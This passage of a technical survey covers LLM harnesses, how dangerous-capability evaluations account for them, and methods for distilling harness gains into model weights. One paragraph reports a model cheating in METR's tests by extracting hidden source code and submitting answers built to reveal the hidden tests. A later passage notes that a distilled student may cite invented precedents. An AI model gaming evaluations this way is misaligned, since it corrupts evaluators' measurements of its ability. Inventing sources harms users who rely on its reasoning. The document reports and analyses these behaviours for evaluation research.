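Safety evaluators have to guard against both mistakes. A test of the bare model can understate what users will achieve once somebody builds a better harness. The Duke harness, for example, raised the score on one ARC-AGI-3 game from 0.0% to 97.1%. Testing inside a harness can overstate what the weights contain, as with the theory-of-mind program that used none of GPT-5.4-mini's answers.

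The worry about later improvements is older than the current vocabulary. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed tools, prompts, harnesses and other "post-training enhancements". To compare gains on different benchmarks, they expressed each one as a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a developer spent $C$ on computation to train a model, and would have needed to spend $C'$ to reach the enhanced score by training alone, the gain is

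$$\frac{C'}{C}.$$

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is LATS, a harness that searches through a tree of possible actions. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, GPT-3.5 in LATS outperformed GPT-4 prompted with a few worked examples. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. But LATS tried five options at each of up to eight levels, with two calls for each option, so it used up to $5 \times 8 \times 2 = 80$ times the usual computation per problem.

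Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. These are rough figures from other people's experiments. The estimate for LATS on HotpotQA, about 400, came from a trend line through two data points. The review also includes methods that change the weights, such as training a model to use a calculator, so its overall numbers don't measure harness gains alone. A gain of 10 means that GPT-3.5 matched a model of GPT-4's size on one kind of task while the harness was running, not that GPT-3.5 itself became larger.

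Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should leave a *safety buffer* by introducing protective measures before a model becomes dangerous. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but many people can afford to improve one after its release. This advice has lasted better than their numbers, and the LongCoT scores illustrate the reason for it. If a developer had set a limit of 60% on a comparable test of a dangerous skill, GPT-5.2 would have been well below the limit alone and still below it in the recursive harness, but one night of automated prompt writing would have put it above.

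The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) addresses this directly for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the Code agree to use state-of-the-art *elicitation* in their evaluations. Elicitation usually means getting a model to perform as well as it can, but the Code's definition also covers technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, so that testers can measure the full range that someone could probably attain. Under that definition, it makes no difference whether a harness reveals an ability or adds one.

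The Code requires signatories to at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test the model in conditions that match its expected use, for example with an equivalent harness and tools, based on the products they plan and what they know of products that use similar models. The Code says evaluators should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineers to fix bugs that would make a model look weaker than it is. It lists at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

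These rules rightly include the harness in the test, but they can only require testers to match harnesses that people know about or can foresee. A better one may appear six months after the release, so a safety margin has to cover that possibility. The framework text that METR (2025) hosts has clauses keyed to the Code and includes both such margins and state-of-the-art elicitation.

Good elicitation involves a lot of ordinary troubleshooting. The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for its researchers that covers prompting, building harnesses, using tools, and finding and fixing serious failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with what eight developers disclose. It records practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts per question in some weapons-related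 tests.

Token limits can distort a comparison between harnesses. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own, simpler harnesses. At first, each model had the same token budget in every harness, 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. When METR plotted score against tokens used, the curve for Opus in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. This suggested that the budget might be too small, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens.

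A larger budget would not have solved the problem METR met with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In METR's ReAct harness, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested there. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate answers designed to reveal the hidden tests. The time horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts:

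| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting the attempts as successes would credit the model with answers it found in the test environment, but counting them all as failures probably understates its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the choice of harness may change how the model behaves as well as what it can do. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond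 other leading models.

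## Training a model to work without its harness

Running a harness doesn't change the model's weights, but it produces text that a developer can train on. If the training works, a single call gives users something like the harness's results, without the extra calls or the code to maintain. The single call also lacks any checks that the harness performed, so Zhao and colleagues advise keeping human review in high-stakes uses of a model trained this way.

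### Copying a teacher's answers

Distillation trains one model, the *student*, to imitate another model or system, the *teacher*. In the simplest form, the teacher answers a set of problems, and training adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more probable. If the teacher is a model in a harness, the student sees only the problem $x$ and learns to write the answer $y$ that came out of the harness. Training reduces the loss

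$$-\sum_{n} \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}),$$

where $p_S$ is the student's distribution over the next token and $y_{<n}$ is the part of the answer before token $n$. The loss is small when the student would probably have written every token itself.

An early example was System 2 distillation, which Yu and others introduced in 2024 and named after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. According to *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the method moved the gain from a prompting harness into the model's weights for tasks that take a single exchange.

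The same idea can replace software that guides a model through a business procedure, usually by telling it what to do at every turn. Dennis (2026), in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, trained the procedure into small models. On customer support for Zoom and on insurance claims, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 87–98% of the quality of a leading model that had the whole procedure in its prompt, at about a hundredth of the cost. A model with 3 billion parameters reached only about 82% on some measures. But changing a trained-in procedure requires training and releasing the model again, whereas a company can edit a prompt in a minute.

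When a student model learns by copying, it trains only on continuing text that the teacher wrote. In use, it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes the teacher would never have made, and no training example shows how to recover from them. This problem matters more for long answers. *On-policy distillation* avoids the mismatch by having the student write the answers during training. The teacher then computes next-token probabilities at every position in the student's text, and the student is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's, including at positions that follow its mistakes.

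Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own answers, but it usually gives each answer a single grade. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of answers to each problem, grades them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. If a two-thousand-token answer gets a zero, the grade doesn't show which tokens were wrong, whereas the teacher in on-policy distillation gives a correction for each token.

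### On-policy harness self-distillation

The method that Zhao and colleagues call OPHSD, for *on-policy harness self-distillation*, needs no stronger teacher. The teacher is the same model before training, with the advantage of reading what a harness has prepared. For each training problem, the method works as follows:

1. The student reads the problem alone and writes an answer.
2. The harness runs the student's current weights on the same problem, and the program keeps the final context, the text that the harness's last call would read. For plan-solve this is the problem and a plan. For draft-verify it is the case, a draft label and the retrieved cases.
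3. A frozen copy of the original model reads this final context, followed by the student's answer. At each token of the answer, it computes its probabilities for what should come next.
4. The student's probabilities at the same positions come from the problem and its own answer so far.
5. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the frozen copy's.

The harness's own final answer plays no part. Its work reaches the student only through the context that the frozen copy reads. As a formula, with $\theta$ for the student's weights, $\tilde\theta$ for the frozen copy's, $\hat y$ for the student's answer and $C(x)$ for the harness's final context, the loss is

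$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; \frac{1}{|\hat y|} \sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} \mathrm{KL}\Big( p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid C(x), \hat y_{<n}) \,\Big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n}) \Big).$$

The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs average over problems and over the student's answers, and the sum divided by $|\hat y|$ averages over the tokens of one answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are:

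$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Suppose the student is working on the coefficient problem from the plan-solve example and has just written "the pairs $(2,8)$ and $(8,2)$ are". The frozen copy has read a plan that counts the pairs separately, so it gives "distinct" a probability of 0.8 and "identical" 0.2. The student gives "distinct" 0.3 and "identical" 0.7. The divergence at this token is $0.8\log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2\log(0.2/0.7)$, or about 0.53. If training raises the student's probability for "distinct" to 0.75, the divergence falls to about 0.007. The student never sees the plan, so it can reduce the loss only by becoming more likely to reason this way from the problem itself.

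Zhao and colleagues call their loss *reverse* KL, which normally puts the student's distribution first, but their printed formula puts the teacher's first. The printed version mainly penalizes a student for giving little probability to tokens the teacher rates as likely. The usual reverse KL most heavily penalizes a student for giving high probability to tokens the teacher rates as unlikely. Both losses are zero when the two distributions match, but they can train different behaviour, so anyone repeating the experiment should check which one the published code uses.

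The teacher also has information during training that a user's harness would lack. In mathematics, the planner reads the reference solution before writing the plan, and in classification, the memory bank contains labelled training cases. The student can therefore outperform the harness it learned from.

### Results without the harness

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately for each of three areas, using 10,000 examples per area. They compared OPHSD with GRPO and with OPSD, an otherwise similar self-distillation method that gives the frozen copy the correct answer or solution instead of the harness's context.

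| Version of Qwen3-8B | LawBench (F1) | USPTO (accuracy) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 55.29 | 30.07 | 25.64 (pass@1) |
| Untrained, in the harness | 60.22 | 79.02 | 43.47 (pass@1) |
| GRPO, alone | 62.44 | 90.01 | 66.57 (pass@8) |
| OPSD, alone | 64.25 | 88.01 | 66.68 (pass@8) |
| OPHSD, alone | 69.51 | 90.81 | 69.50 (pass@8) |
| OPHSD, in the harness | 68.41 | 83.62 | 69.13 (pass@8) |

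OPHSD has the best score without a harness in all three columns. Its retained share is 1.24 on USPTO and 2.9 on LawBench. But GRPO, which never used a harness, has shares of 1.22 and 1.45 by the same calculation, so the harness isn't needed to explain most of the rise on USPTO. Any reasonable training on 10,000 labelled reactions seems to teach this model the ten reaction types, which it barely knew before.

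OPHSD outscores OPSD by 5.3 points on LawBench and by 2.8 in each of the other areas. Because the two methods differ mainly in the teacher's input, these leads are a better estimate of what the harness contributed than OPHSD's gain over the untrained model.

In the mathematics column, the untrained scores are for a single answer (pass@1), while the trained scores are pass@8. A problem that the model solves on a quarter of its tries has a pass@8 of 90% without any training. The rise from 25.64 to 69.50 therefore doesn't measure improvement, and the published scores aren't enough to calculate a retained share for mathematics. OPHSD also doesn't consistently beat GRPO. On HMMT 2025, it scored 53.33% against GRPO's 45.00%, a difference of two and a half problems out of 30, but on AIME 2024 GRPO was ahead by 83.33% to 79.17%.

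Every trained score in the table is the highest that its method reached in repeated tests during training, 20 for the classification models and 15 for the mathematics models. Zhao and colleagues consider this fair because the same rule applies to all methods. It still makes every score somewhat too high and favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. Even a modest bias of this kind could erase the 0.8-point lead over GRPO on USPTO. However, the rule also hides a weakness of OPSD, whose mathematics scores fell quickly after a good start. Its answers became much shorter after about 40 training steps, perhaps because a teacher that is given the solution can reach it with little reasoning.

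More direct evidence suggests that the mathematics student learned something from plan-solve. Zhao and colleagues sorted the problems by whether the untrained model solved them alone, only in the harness, or not at all. After training, the pass rate without the harness rose by 85% in relative terms on the problems the model had solved only in the harness. Some of this rise would appear without training, because a model will often do better on a second try at a problem it first failed by bad luck. The coefficient problem is a clearer illustration. Working without the harness, the OPHSD student checked whether the two pairs were the same, concluded that they were distinct, and got the right answer in seven of eight tries. The OPSD student counted the pair once in the published example and failed all eight tries.

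### Why the old harness can hurt

Putting the trained student back in its harness made no real difference in mathematics, but it lowered the score by 1.1 points on LawBench and 7.2 on USPTO. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drops to interference from misleading precedents, as in the homicide case.

The drop on USPTO could also have the same cause as the losses from self-review. The trained student is right 91% of the time, so the harness has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct an error. The same harness helped the untrained model because that model was right only 30% of the time. The trained student needs a different harness, perhaps one that retrieves cases only when the student's confidence is low.

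### Citing precedents that nobody supplied

For the classification tasks, Zhao and colleagues also looked at how the student reasons without the harness. At each of three stages of training, they had GPT-4o read 40 of the student's reasoning traces and note whether each cited a specific past case as evidence, although the student's prompt contained no such cases.

| Task and method | Early | Middle | Late |
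|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, OPHSD | 7.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| LawBench, GRPO | 6.3% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| USPTO, OPHSD | 7.5% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| USPTO, GRPO | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

The habit came from the harness, since neither GRPO nor OPSD ever produced it in more than 10% of traces. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the student learned the form of the harness's reasoning without the contents of its memory bank. The student argues that a similar case had a certain outcome for a certain reason, and that the current case should have the same outcome.

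GPT-4o checked only whether a trace cited a case, not whether the case exists. The trained student still cites precedents but can no longer retrieve them, so it may well invent cases or misstate real ones. With the harness, a user could look up the retrieved cases. The trained student's stated reasons are therefore harder to trust, even though it scores better.

### Gains in what the model writes and in what it sees

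Tian and colleagues tested more directly which gains remain when the harness is reverted to a simpler version. In their main benchmark, DeepPlanning, a model plans a trip of several days using search tools, and a program scores the plan from 0 to 1. They first used an automatic search with the model Kimi K3 to improve the harness for two small Qwen models. They then collected each model's own runs in the improved harness, kept up to three of the best per task, and trained the model on them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

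The next table gives scores on 72 tasks used in neither the search nor the training. The last column shows the retained share of the gain from improving the harness, using the original harness as the baseline instead of no harness.

| Model and added weights | Original harness | Improved harness | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.164 | 0.297 | |
| 4B, attention layers | 0.290 | 0.379 | 0.95 |
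| 4B, attention and feed-forward layers | 0.259 | 0.359 | 0.71 |
| 9B, untrained | 0.323 | 0.442 | |
| 9B, attention layers | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.40 |
| 9B, attention and feed-forward layers | 0.454 | 0.449 | 1.10 |

With the better choice of layers, each model kept nearly all of the gain. The choice mattered a lot, and nobody could have predicted that the smaller model would do better with fewer trained layers. After training, the improved harness still added about 0.09 for the 4B model but nothing for the 9B model.

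Training on runs with shuffled answers made a model worse, so the benefit depended on the content of the runs and not just on practice with their format. But selecting the best runs is also a training signal, and some of the improvement may come from it.

The result was different on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites. The search raised the score by 0.09 on 117 unseen tasks, mainly by showing the model its last two pages instead of one. Training on those runs added nothing. Tian and colleagues conclude that developers can train a model to reproduce gains that came from changing its output, such as avoiding loops and delivering the plan on time, but should keep the harness for gains that came from changing its input. Training can't supply the contents of a page that is no longer in the model's context.

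### Harness Annealing

OPHSD removes the harness in one step. Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, remove it in stages, for agents that answer questions about large collections of code. They used four nested harnesses:

1. The first provides only tools for searching and reading the code, with basic safeguards.
2. The second adds state: the recent history, a record of progress and a warning about repeated actions.
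3. The third adds a workflow of locating the relevant code, reading it, connecting the pieces and answering.
4. The fourth adds verification, which checks the draft answer and allows at most two further searches to repair it.

The model keeps its tools throughout, so the aim is to transfer the control decisions rather than access to the code. Ordinary imitation is poorly suited to this. Suppose that in a successful run the verifier rejects a draft and the model then searches further. A student that copies the run learns to search after a rejection, but not to notice by itself that its evidence is thin, which it must do once the verifier is gone.

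Yang and colleagues therefore cut each run into single decisions with three parts: what the model observed, a judgement about what to do next, and the action. A program writes the judgement by fixed rules from the record of the run, and the student learns to produce both the judgement and the action. If OBS, THINK and ACT stand for the three parts, the loss for one decision is

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{THINK}, \text{ACT} \mid \text{OBS}).$$

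The student first learns from runs in the full harness. Three later stages add runs without verification, then without the workflow, then with tools alone. Each stage repeats some earlier material, and the first two also include examples where some of the harness's instructions are deleted from the input but the target judgement stays the same.

After each stage, Yang and colleagues tested the model in all four harnesses. These are scores out of 100 for Qwen3.5-9B in the weakest and strongest of them, on two sets of questions:

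| Training so far | SWE-QA, tools alone | SWE-QA, full harness | SWE-QA-Pro, tools alone | SWE-QA-Pro, full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.93 | 66.79 | 57.96 | 66.39 |
| Full-harness runs | 71.99 | 75.70 | 74.64 | 78.25 |
| Then runs without verification | 77.41 | 75.66 | 77.06 | 77.54 |
| Then runs without the workflow | 77.00 | 76.45 | 77.73 | 78.30 |
| Then runs with tools alone | 76.30 | 74.16 | 77.12 | 77.47 |

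On SWE-QA, the untrained model scored 6.9 points lower with tools alone than in the full harness. After two stages of annealing, it scored 77.00 with tools alone, slightly more than in the full harness. Most of the benefit on this test came from the first stage of annealing, and the last stage lowered the score a little. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had less to gain, and its score with tools alone rose from 80.60 after full-harness training to 81.00 after the second stage.

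Direct imitation of complete runs made the 9B model much worse at working with tools alone. Its SWE-QA score fell from 59.93 to between 16.51 and 32.45, depending on which harness the runs came from. With the state layer restored, the same models scored between 58 and 66. Extreme dependence on a harness can't fully explain these results, because the model that scored 32.45 was both trained and tested with tools alone. Something else in the recipe must have failed too. The two recipes also differed in the number of training steps and trained tokens.

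Yang and colleagues also applied the decision-by-decision method to runs with tools alone, without any annealing. That model scored 72.48 on SWE-QA and 77.52 on SWE-QA-Pro, both higher than the model trained on full-harness runs. The model from the second annealing stage scored 4.5 points higher still on SWE-QA but only 0.2 higher on SWE-QA-Pro, and it had more training. The format of the training examples seems to have mattered more than the harness used for the runs.

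GPT-5.5 produced the runs the student was trained on, so the student was also learning from a much stronger model. On SWE-QA, the untrained model gained 6.9 points from the harness and the student gained 17.1 without it, which gives a retained share of 2.5. Most of the student's gain therefore can't be the harness gain moving into the weights. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and may have favoured answers that resemble its own. Each training run used a single random seed, so a difference of a point or two between stages may be chance.

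A separate test supports the claim that the student took over at least one control decision. Yang and colleagues showed the 9B model 395 moments from earlier runs and checked whether it would correctly stop or continue. With the harness's instructions deleted, its score on this choice rose from 64.4 before annealing to 87.8 after the last stage. Its choice of the next tool hardly changed, at 96–97% throughout. The improvement was thus mainly in knowing when to stop. (In this test the model first read the original run's reasoning, so it didn't have to reach the judgement unaided.)

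### Training that keeps the harness

Other developers train a model inside a harness they don't plan to remove. In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue against training a model to do bookkeeping that a program does more reliably. Their search agent, built on gpt-oss-20b, decides what to search for, which documents to keep, what to verify and when to stop. The harness stores the documents, removes duplicates, tracks which names occur in which documents, and shows the model a short summary at each step.

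The agent learned the interface from 899 runs by GPT-5.4, then trained with reinforcement learning on questions about company filings. Across eight benchmarks, it found and kept 73.0% of the relevant documents on average, 11.4 percentage points more than the next best open search agent. Its lead was larger on the four benchmarks not used in its training.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the model on 100 questions with seven features of the harness switched off, including the importance ratings for documents, the record of names and the verification tool. The model could still search, read documents and select them. The share of relevant documents in its final selection fell from 58.4% to 51.3%, so it kept most of its performance without having been trained for this condition. When they switched off the features one at a time, the model usually searched more often and opened and verified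 far fewer documents on the questions it then failed.

*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) alternates between improving the harness and training the model's weights. In each round, a language model reads failed runs and repairs the harness, then the student model trains on its own successful runs in the repaired version. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the average score of two Qwen3 models using a Python tool rose from 58.5% to 73.5% after one round and to 78.9% after two.

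Chen and colleagues use the term *harness debt* for the risk that a student trained this way comes to rely on the harness and does badly without it. They say their method reduces this debt because accuracy rises with every round. But they measured accuracy with the harness in place, so it could rise even if the debt were growing. Showing that the debt had shrunk would require testing the model without the harness.

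In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 4 12B as a customer-service agent that reads company policy from a set of documents. After failed conversations, the same model wrote new rules into the documents. They then trained its weights with GRPO while the rules were in its context. The table shows the share of conversations that each combination of documents and weights handled correctly.

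| Combination | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents, untrained weights | 72.6% | 56.0% |
| New rules only | 77.4% | 68.5% |
| Trained weights only | 78.3% | 62.5% |
| Both | 85.1% | 75.5% |

Without the rules, the trained weights kept some of the improvement but hardly any of the facts the rules contained. On airline tasks that involve a baggage allowance, success rose only from 15.0% to 17.5% with the trained weights alone, compared with 42.5% with the rules alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that the allowance formula was always in the context during training, so the reward never depended on remembering it. The trained weights did make the agent more consistent. On airline tasks that the original agent had always solved, the trained weights alone succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 93% for the rules alone.

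A model's weights can absorb some of what it sees in context during training. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a coding agent that learned with written advice on how to repair particular kinds of fault. The agent kept the gains from that advice after it was removed, but performance fell by up to 7.7 points without the tools and automatic checks that had developed alongside the agent. The two results are consistent if a model can absorb a way of working more easily than a table of baggage fees, though the training methods also differed.

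### Dependence on one harness

A model trained in one harness may learn that harness's conventions along with the task. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives examples. A model can come to depend on the order in which its harness arranges the history, and do worse when another harness uses a different order. It can also rely on the harness's signals for when to reflect and when to stop, and then fail to plan in a harness that doesn't provide them.

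A harness can also be tuned to a model, and training the model afterwards can make it perform worse in that harness. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, first tuned a harness for Qwen3-Coder on seven business tasks, which raised its average success from 29.2% to 78.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.6% in the same harness. They then trained the Qwen model on a mix of Gemini's successful runs and its own, and its score in the tuned harness fell to 63.1%. The same recipe in the original harness raised Qwen's score from 29.2% to 35.5%.

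Yu and colleagues found that the student had picked up Gemini's knowledge, but also a style of planning it couldn't carry through. In one payroll audit, it worked out the right answer, kept rechecking it and never submitted it. They conclude that the new style no longer suited a harness built around the old one. However, the same planning failures appeared in the original harness. A model that fails 71% of its tasks has fewer successes that bad planning could undo and more failures that new knowledge could fix, which could explain part of the contrast between the two harnesses. When Gemini rewrote only the step where the student had gone wrong, the student scored 79.7% in the tuned harness, slightly above the starting point.

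Some companies accept that the model depends on its harness. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running reinforcement learning for its coding models in the same harness that customers use. Earlier training also includes runs from other harnesses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) deliberately varies the harness. Its developers found commercial harnesses too tightly built to change one feature at a time, so they wrote a family of small ones that share a basic loop and differ in chosen details.

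Training in one harness carries over to others to some extent. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained only in the ZeroClaw harness improved by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three raised those scores by 9.5 and 20.3 points, and also gave better results in ZeroClaw than training in ZeroClaw alone. But the second model was tested only in harnesses it had trained in, so its larger gains don't show that training in a variety of harnesses prepares a model for an unfamiliar one.

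The evidence that training helps a model in unfamiliar harnesses is weaker. A controlled comparison in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found modest gains in the harnesses used for training and no significant gain in one used only for testing. The choice of test harness changed the score much more than the training did. *Harness-S* (2026) reports more success with a 4B model that learned from several related harnesses. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, which were not used in its training, the model beat models trained by other methods, but it scored lower in both than in the harness it had trained for.

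## Limits on what a model of the same size can absorb

Most of the students that learned to work without a harness either copied an easy one, with only two calls, or learned from a much stronger model. Gai and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the harness searches through many possibilities and the student is the same size as the model inside it. None of these students matched its teacher. Gai and colleagues also prove, under one assumption, that there are searches no student of a certain kind can reproduce, but the proof explains less of the experimental results than one might expect.

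### Bracket strings and Sokoban

Most of the experiments used a two-layer model with 0.68 million parameters, about 1/12,000 the size of Qwen3-8B. Researchers can train a model this small from scratch many times, changing one thing at a time.

One task was to write a string of 64 brackets of four types in which every bracket closes properly, so `([]{})` is valid and `([)]` is not. The other was to solve Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box onto a target, on a 5 × 5 grid with up to three walls. Each task had an ordinary test, which resembled the training data, and a shifted one. The shifted bracket test reversed the frequencies of the four types, and the shifted Sokoban test had more puzzles with long solutions.

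In the first harness, called VGB, the model proposes a next symbol or move $a$ after the partial answer $s$. A verifier estimates $V(s)$, the chance that the model would finish correctly from $s$, and $V(s,a)$, the same chance after the proposed step. The harness then backtracks with probability

$$\max\left(\varepsilon,\; 1 - \frac{V(s,a)}{V(s)}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small minimum. If a move reduces the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.15, the harness takes it back three times out of four.

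The second harness, used only for Sokoban, was A* search, a standard method for finding short paths. It keeps a queue of positions and expands the one with the smallest $f = g + h$, where $g$ is the number of moves so far and $h$ is the distance from the box to the target. Ordinary A* adds every position one move away to the queue, but this version added only those reached by the two moves to which the model assigned the highest probability.

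Gai and colleagues wrote out each run as a text listing every step, including those the harness undid, and trained students to produce such texts. At test time, each student wrote the whole search without a harness or verifier.

Students that learned only from these traces did worse than the original model. Students that started from the original model and trained on a mixture of traces and ordinary correct solutions performed about as well as that model, well below the teacher. Gai and colleagues varied the share of ordinary solutions from 0 to 100%, the number of traces from 1,000 to 20,000, the length of training, the format of the traces and the puzzles they came from. Raising the share of ordinary solutions from 0 to 30% reversed the decline caused by the traces, but almost no change after that improved the results.

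This is good evidence that a better mixture or more of the same data would not have closed the gap. It is weaker evidence that the student was too small, because the teachers had a lot of help. In one version of VGB, the verifier estimated $V$ by letting the model finish the answer 1,000 times and counting the successes. The trace contains only the resulting score, rounded to one of ten levels, so the student had to guess the outcome of a thousand attempts it never saw. The harness that generated the training traces had used only one attempt per estimate, so the student was also compared with a better teacher than the one it had copied. (In other versions, a small trained classifier supplied the scores, and the students fell short there too.)

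The A* harness solved 99% of the ordinary puzzles and 98% of the shifted ones, mostly because of its search program, which the student had to replace. A 5 × 5 grid has at most 25 × 24 = 600 arrangements of player and box, which ordinary A* can search without a model. The model's guidance shortened the traces by about 36%.

### Larger students, simpler harnesses and longer reasoning

Gai and colleagues varied the student's size from 0.10 million to 11.5 million parameters while keeping the teacher the same. With VGB on Sokoban, the largest students outperformed the teacher on both tests. With A*, the students remained behind the teacher, but the gap shrank from 65 points to 13. Larger networks tend to learn most tasks better, so these results don't show that the smaller ones lacked the capacity for the search in particular.

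They also tried a simpler harness for the bracket task. When a verifier reports a mistake, this harness deletes the last four symbols and lets the model write them again. The student learns to write a backtracking marker of its own. These are some of the results:

| System | Ordinary strings | Shifted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Model in the harness, with a perfect verifier | 99.6% | 87.3% |
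| Student, using its own backtracking marker | 97.0% | 67.7% |
| Same student, writing straight through | 95.7% | 47.0% |
| Student trained on random artificial mistakes, using its own marker | 96.3% | 68.3% |

Gai and colleagues say the student recovers the teacher's accuracy on ordinary strings, but measured against the harness with a perfect verifier, its retained share is 0.47 on ordinary strings and 0.12 on shifted ones. Whenever the student writes the marker, it still needs a small program to delete four symbols. Practice at repairing artificial mistakes worked about as well as training on the teacher's runs (last row), which suggests that those runs were not essential.

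The clearest improvement came from letting a model write out more of its reasoning (its *chain of thought*). A three-layer model evaluated expressions with 20 operations, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. For example, $(3+5) \times 4$ becomes $8 \times 4$ and then 10, the remainder of 32. The model learned to write the first $L$ of the 20 steps and then state the answer. The harness sampled 16 candidates for each step and kept one that matched the correct solution.

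The harness scored well for every $L$, as expected of a program that can look up the correct steps. Without it, the model did badly when $L$ was small, improved sharply between 18 and 19 written steps, and then matched the harness. It apparently could not handle even two unwritten operations. The model was trained on correct solutions rather than traces of the harness, so the experiment shows what a longer chain can do, but not that a student can learn to produce one from a harness.

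### A path through five nodes

The theorem concerns a very simple harness, with a model too simple to be called intelligent. An example problem has five nodes with one-way links, or *edges*, from 1 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. The question is whether a path leads from node 1 to node 5.

The model in this harness can only say whether there is an edge from one given node to another. That is trivial, because the input contains a table with a 1 for every edge and a 0 for every missing one. The harness combines these answers by *breadth-first search*. It starts at node 1, asks which unvisited nodes it can reach in one step, and repeats this from the nodes it has just found:

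| Round | Search from | Unvisited nodes | Calls | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The harness reaches node 5 after nine calls, so the answer is yes. Without the edge from 3 to 4, the harness finds nothing in round 2 and returns "no" after eight calls. The search needs at most $N^2$ calls for $N$ nodes, and the harness stores only a few bits per node.

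A student without the harness must read the whole table and answer the same question. Current language models are *transformers*, networks that pass all their tokens through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to process at once but doesn't add layers. But a path can have any number of steps, and each step depends on the ones before it.

### Why a short chain of thought is not enough

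The proof compares two classes of yes-or-no problems:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.
- **NL** contains the problems that a machine can solve by lucky guessing with very little memory, which grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

Deciding whether a path exists between two nodes of a graph is in NL, because a nondeterministic machine can guess the next node at every step and store only its current node and the number of steps taken. This problem is also one of the hardest in NL. A machine with so little memory has relatively few possible states, so we can draw a graph with a node for each state and an edge for each legal move. The machine can reach "yes" exactly when this graph has a path from the starting state to an accepting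 state. Very simple circuits can translate any problem in NL into a path problem this way.

Gai and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Earlier theorems show that circuits in TC⁰ can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision.
2. Suppose the student may also write a short chain of thought, of about $c \log_2(n+1)$ tokens for an input of length $n$, where $c$ is a constant. If $k$ is the number of different tokens, the number of possible chains is roughly
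$$k^{\,c\log_2(n+1)} = (n+1)^{\,c\log_2 k},$$
which is only a power of $n+1$.
3. A circuit can therefore have a separate part for every possible chain. Each part checks whether the student would write that chain and then answer yes, and a final OR gate combines the results. This adds two levels of gates, so the student with its short chain is still in TC⁰.
4. If such a student could decide whether a path exists in every graph, the path problem would be in TC⁰. Since every problem in NL translates into it, all of NL would be in TC⁰.

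Most complexity theorists believe that NL is not contained in TC⁰. If they are right, no such student exists, so no training method can produce one.

### How far the theorem reaches

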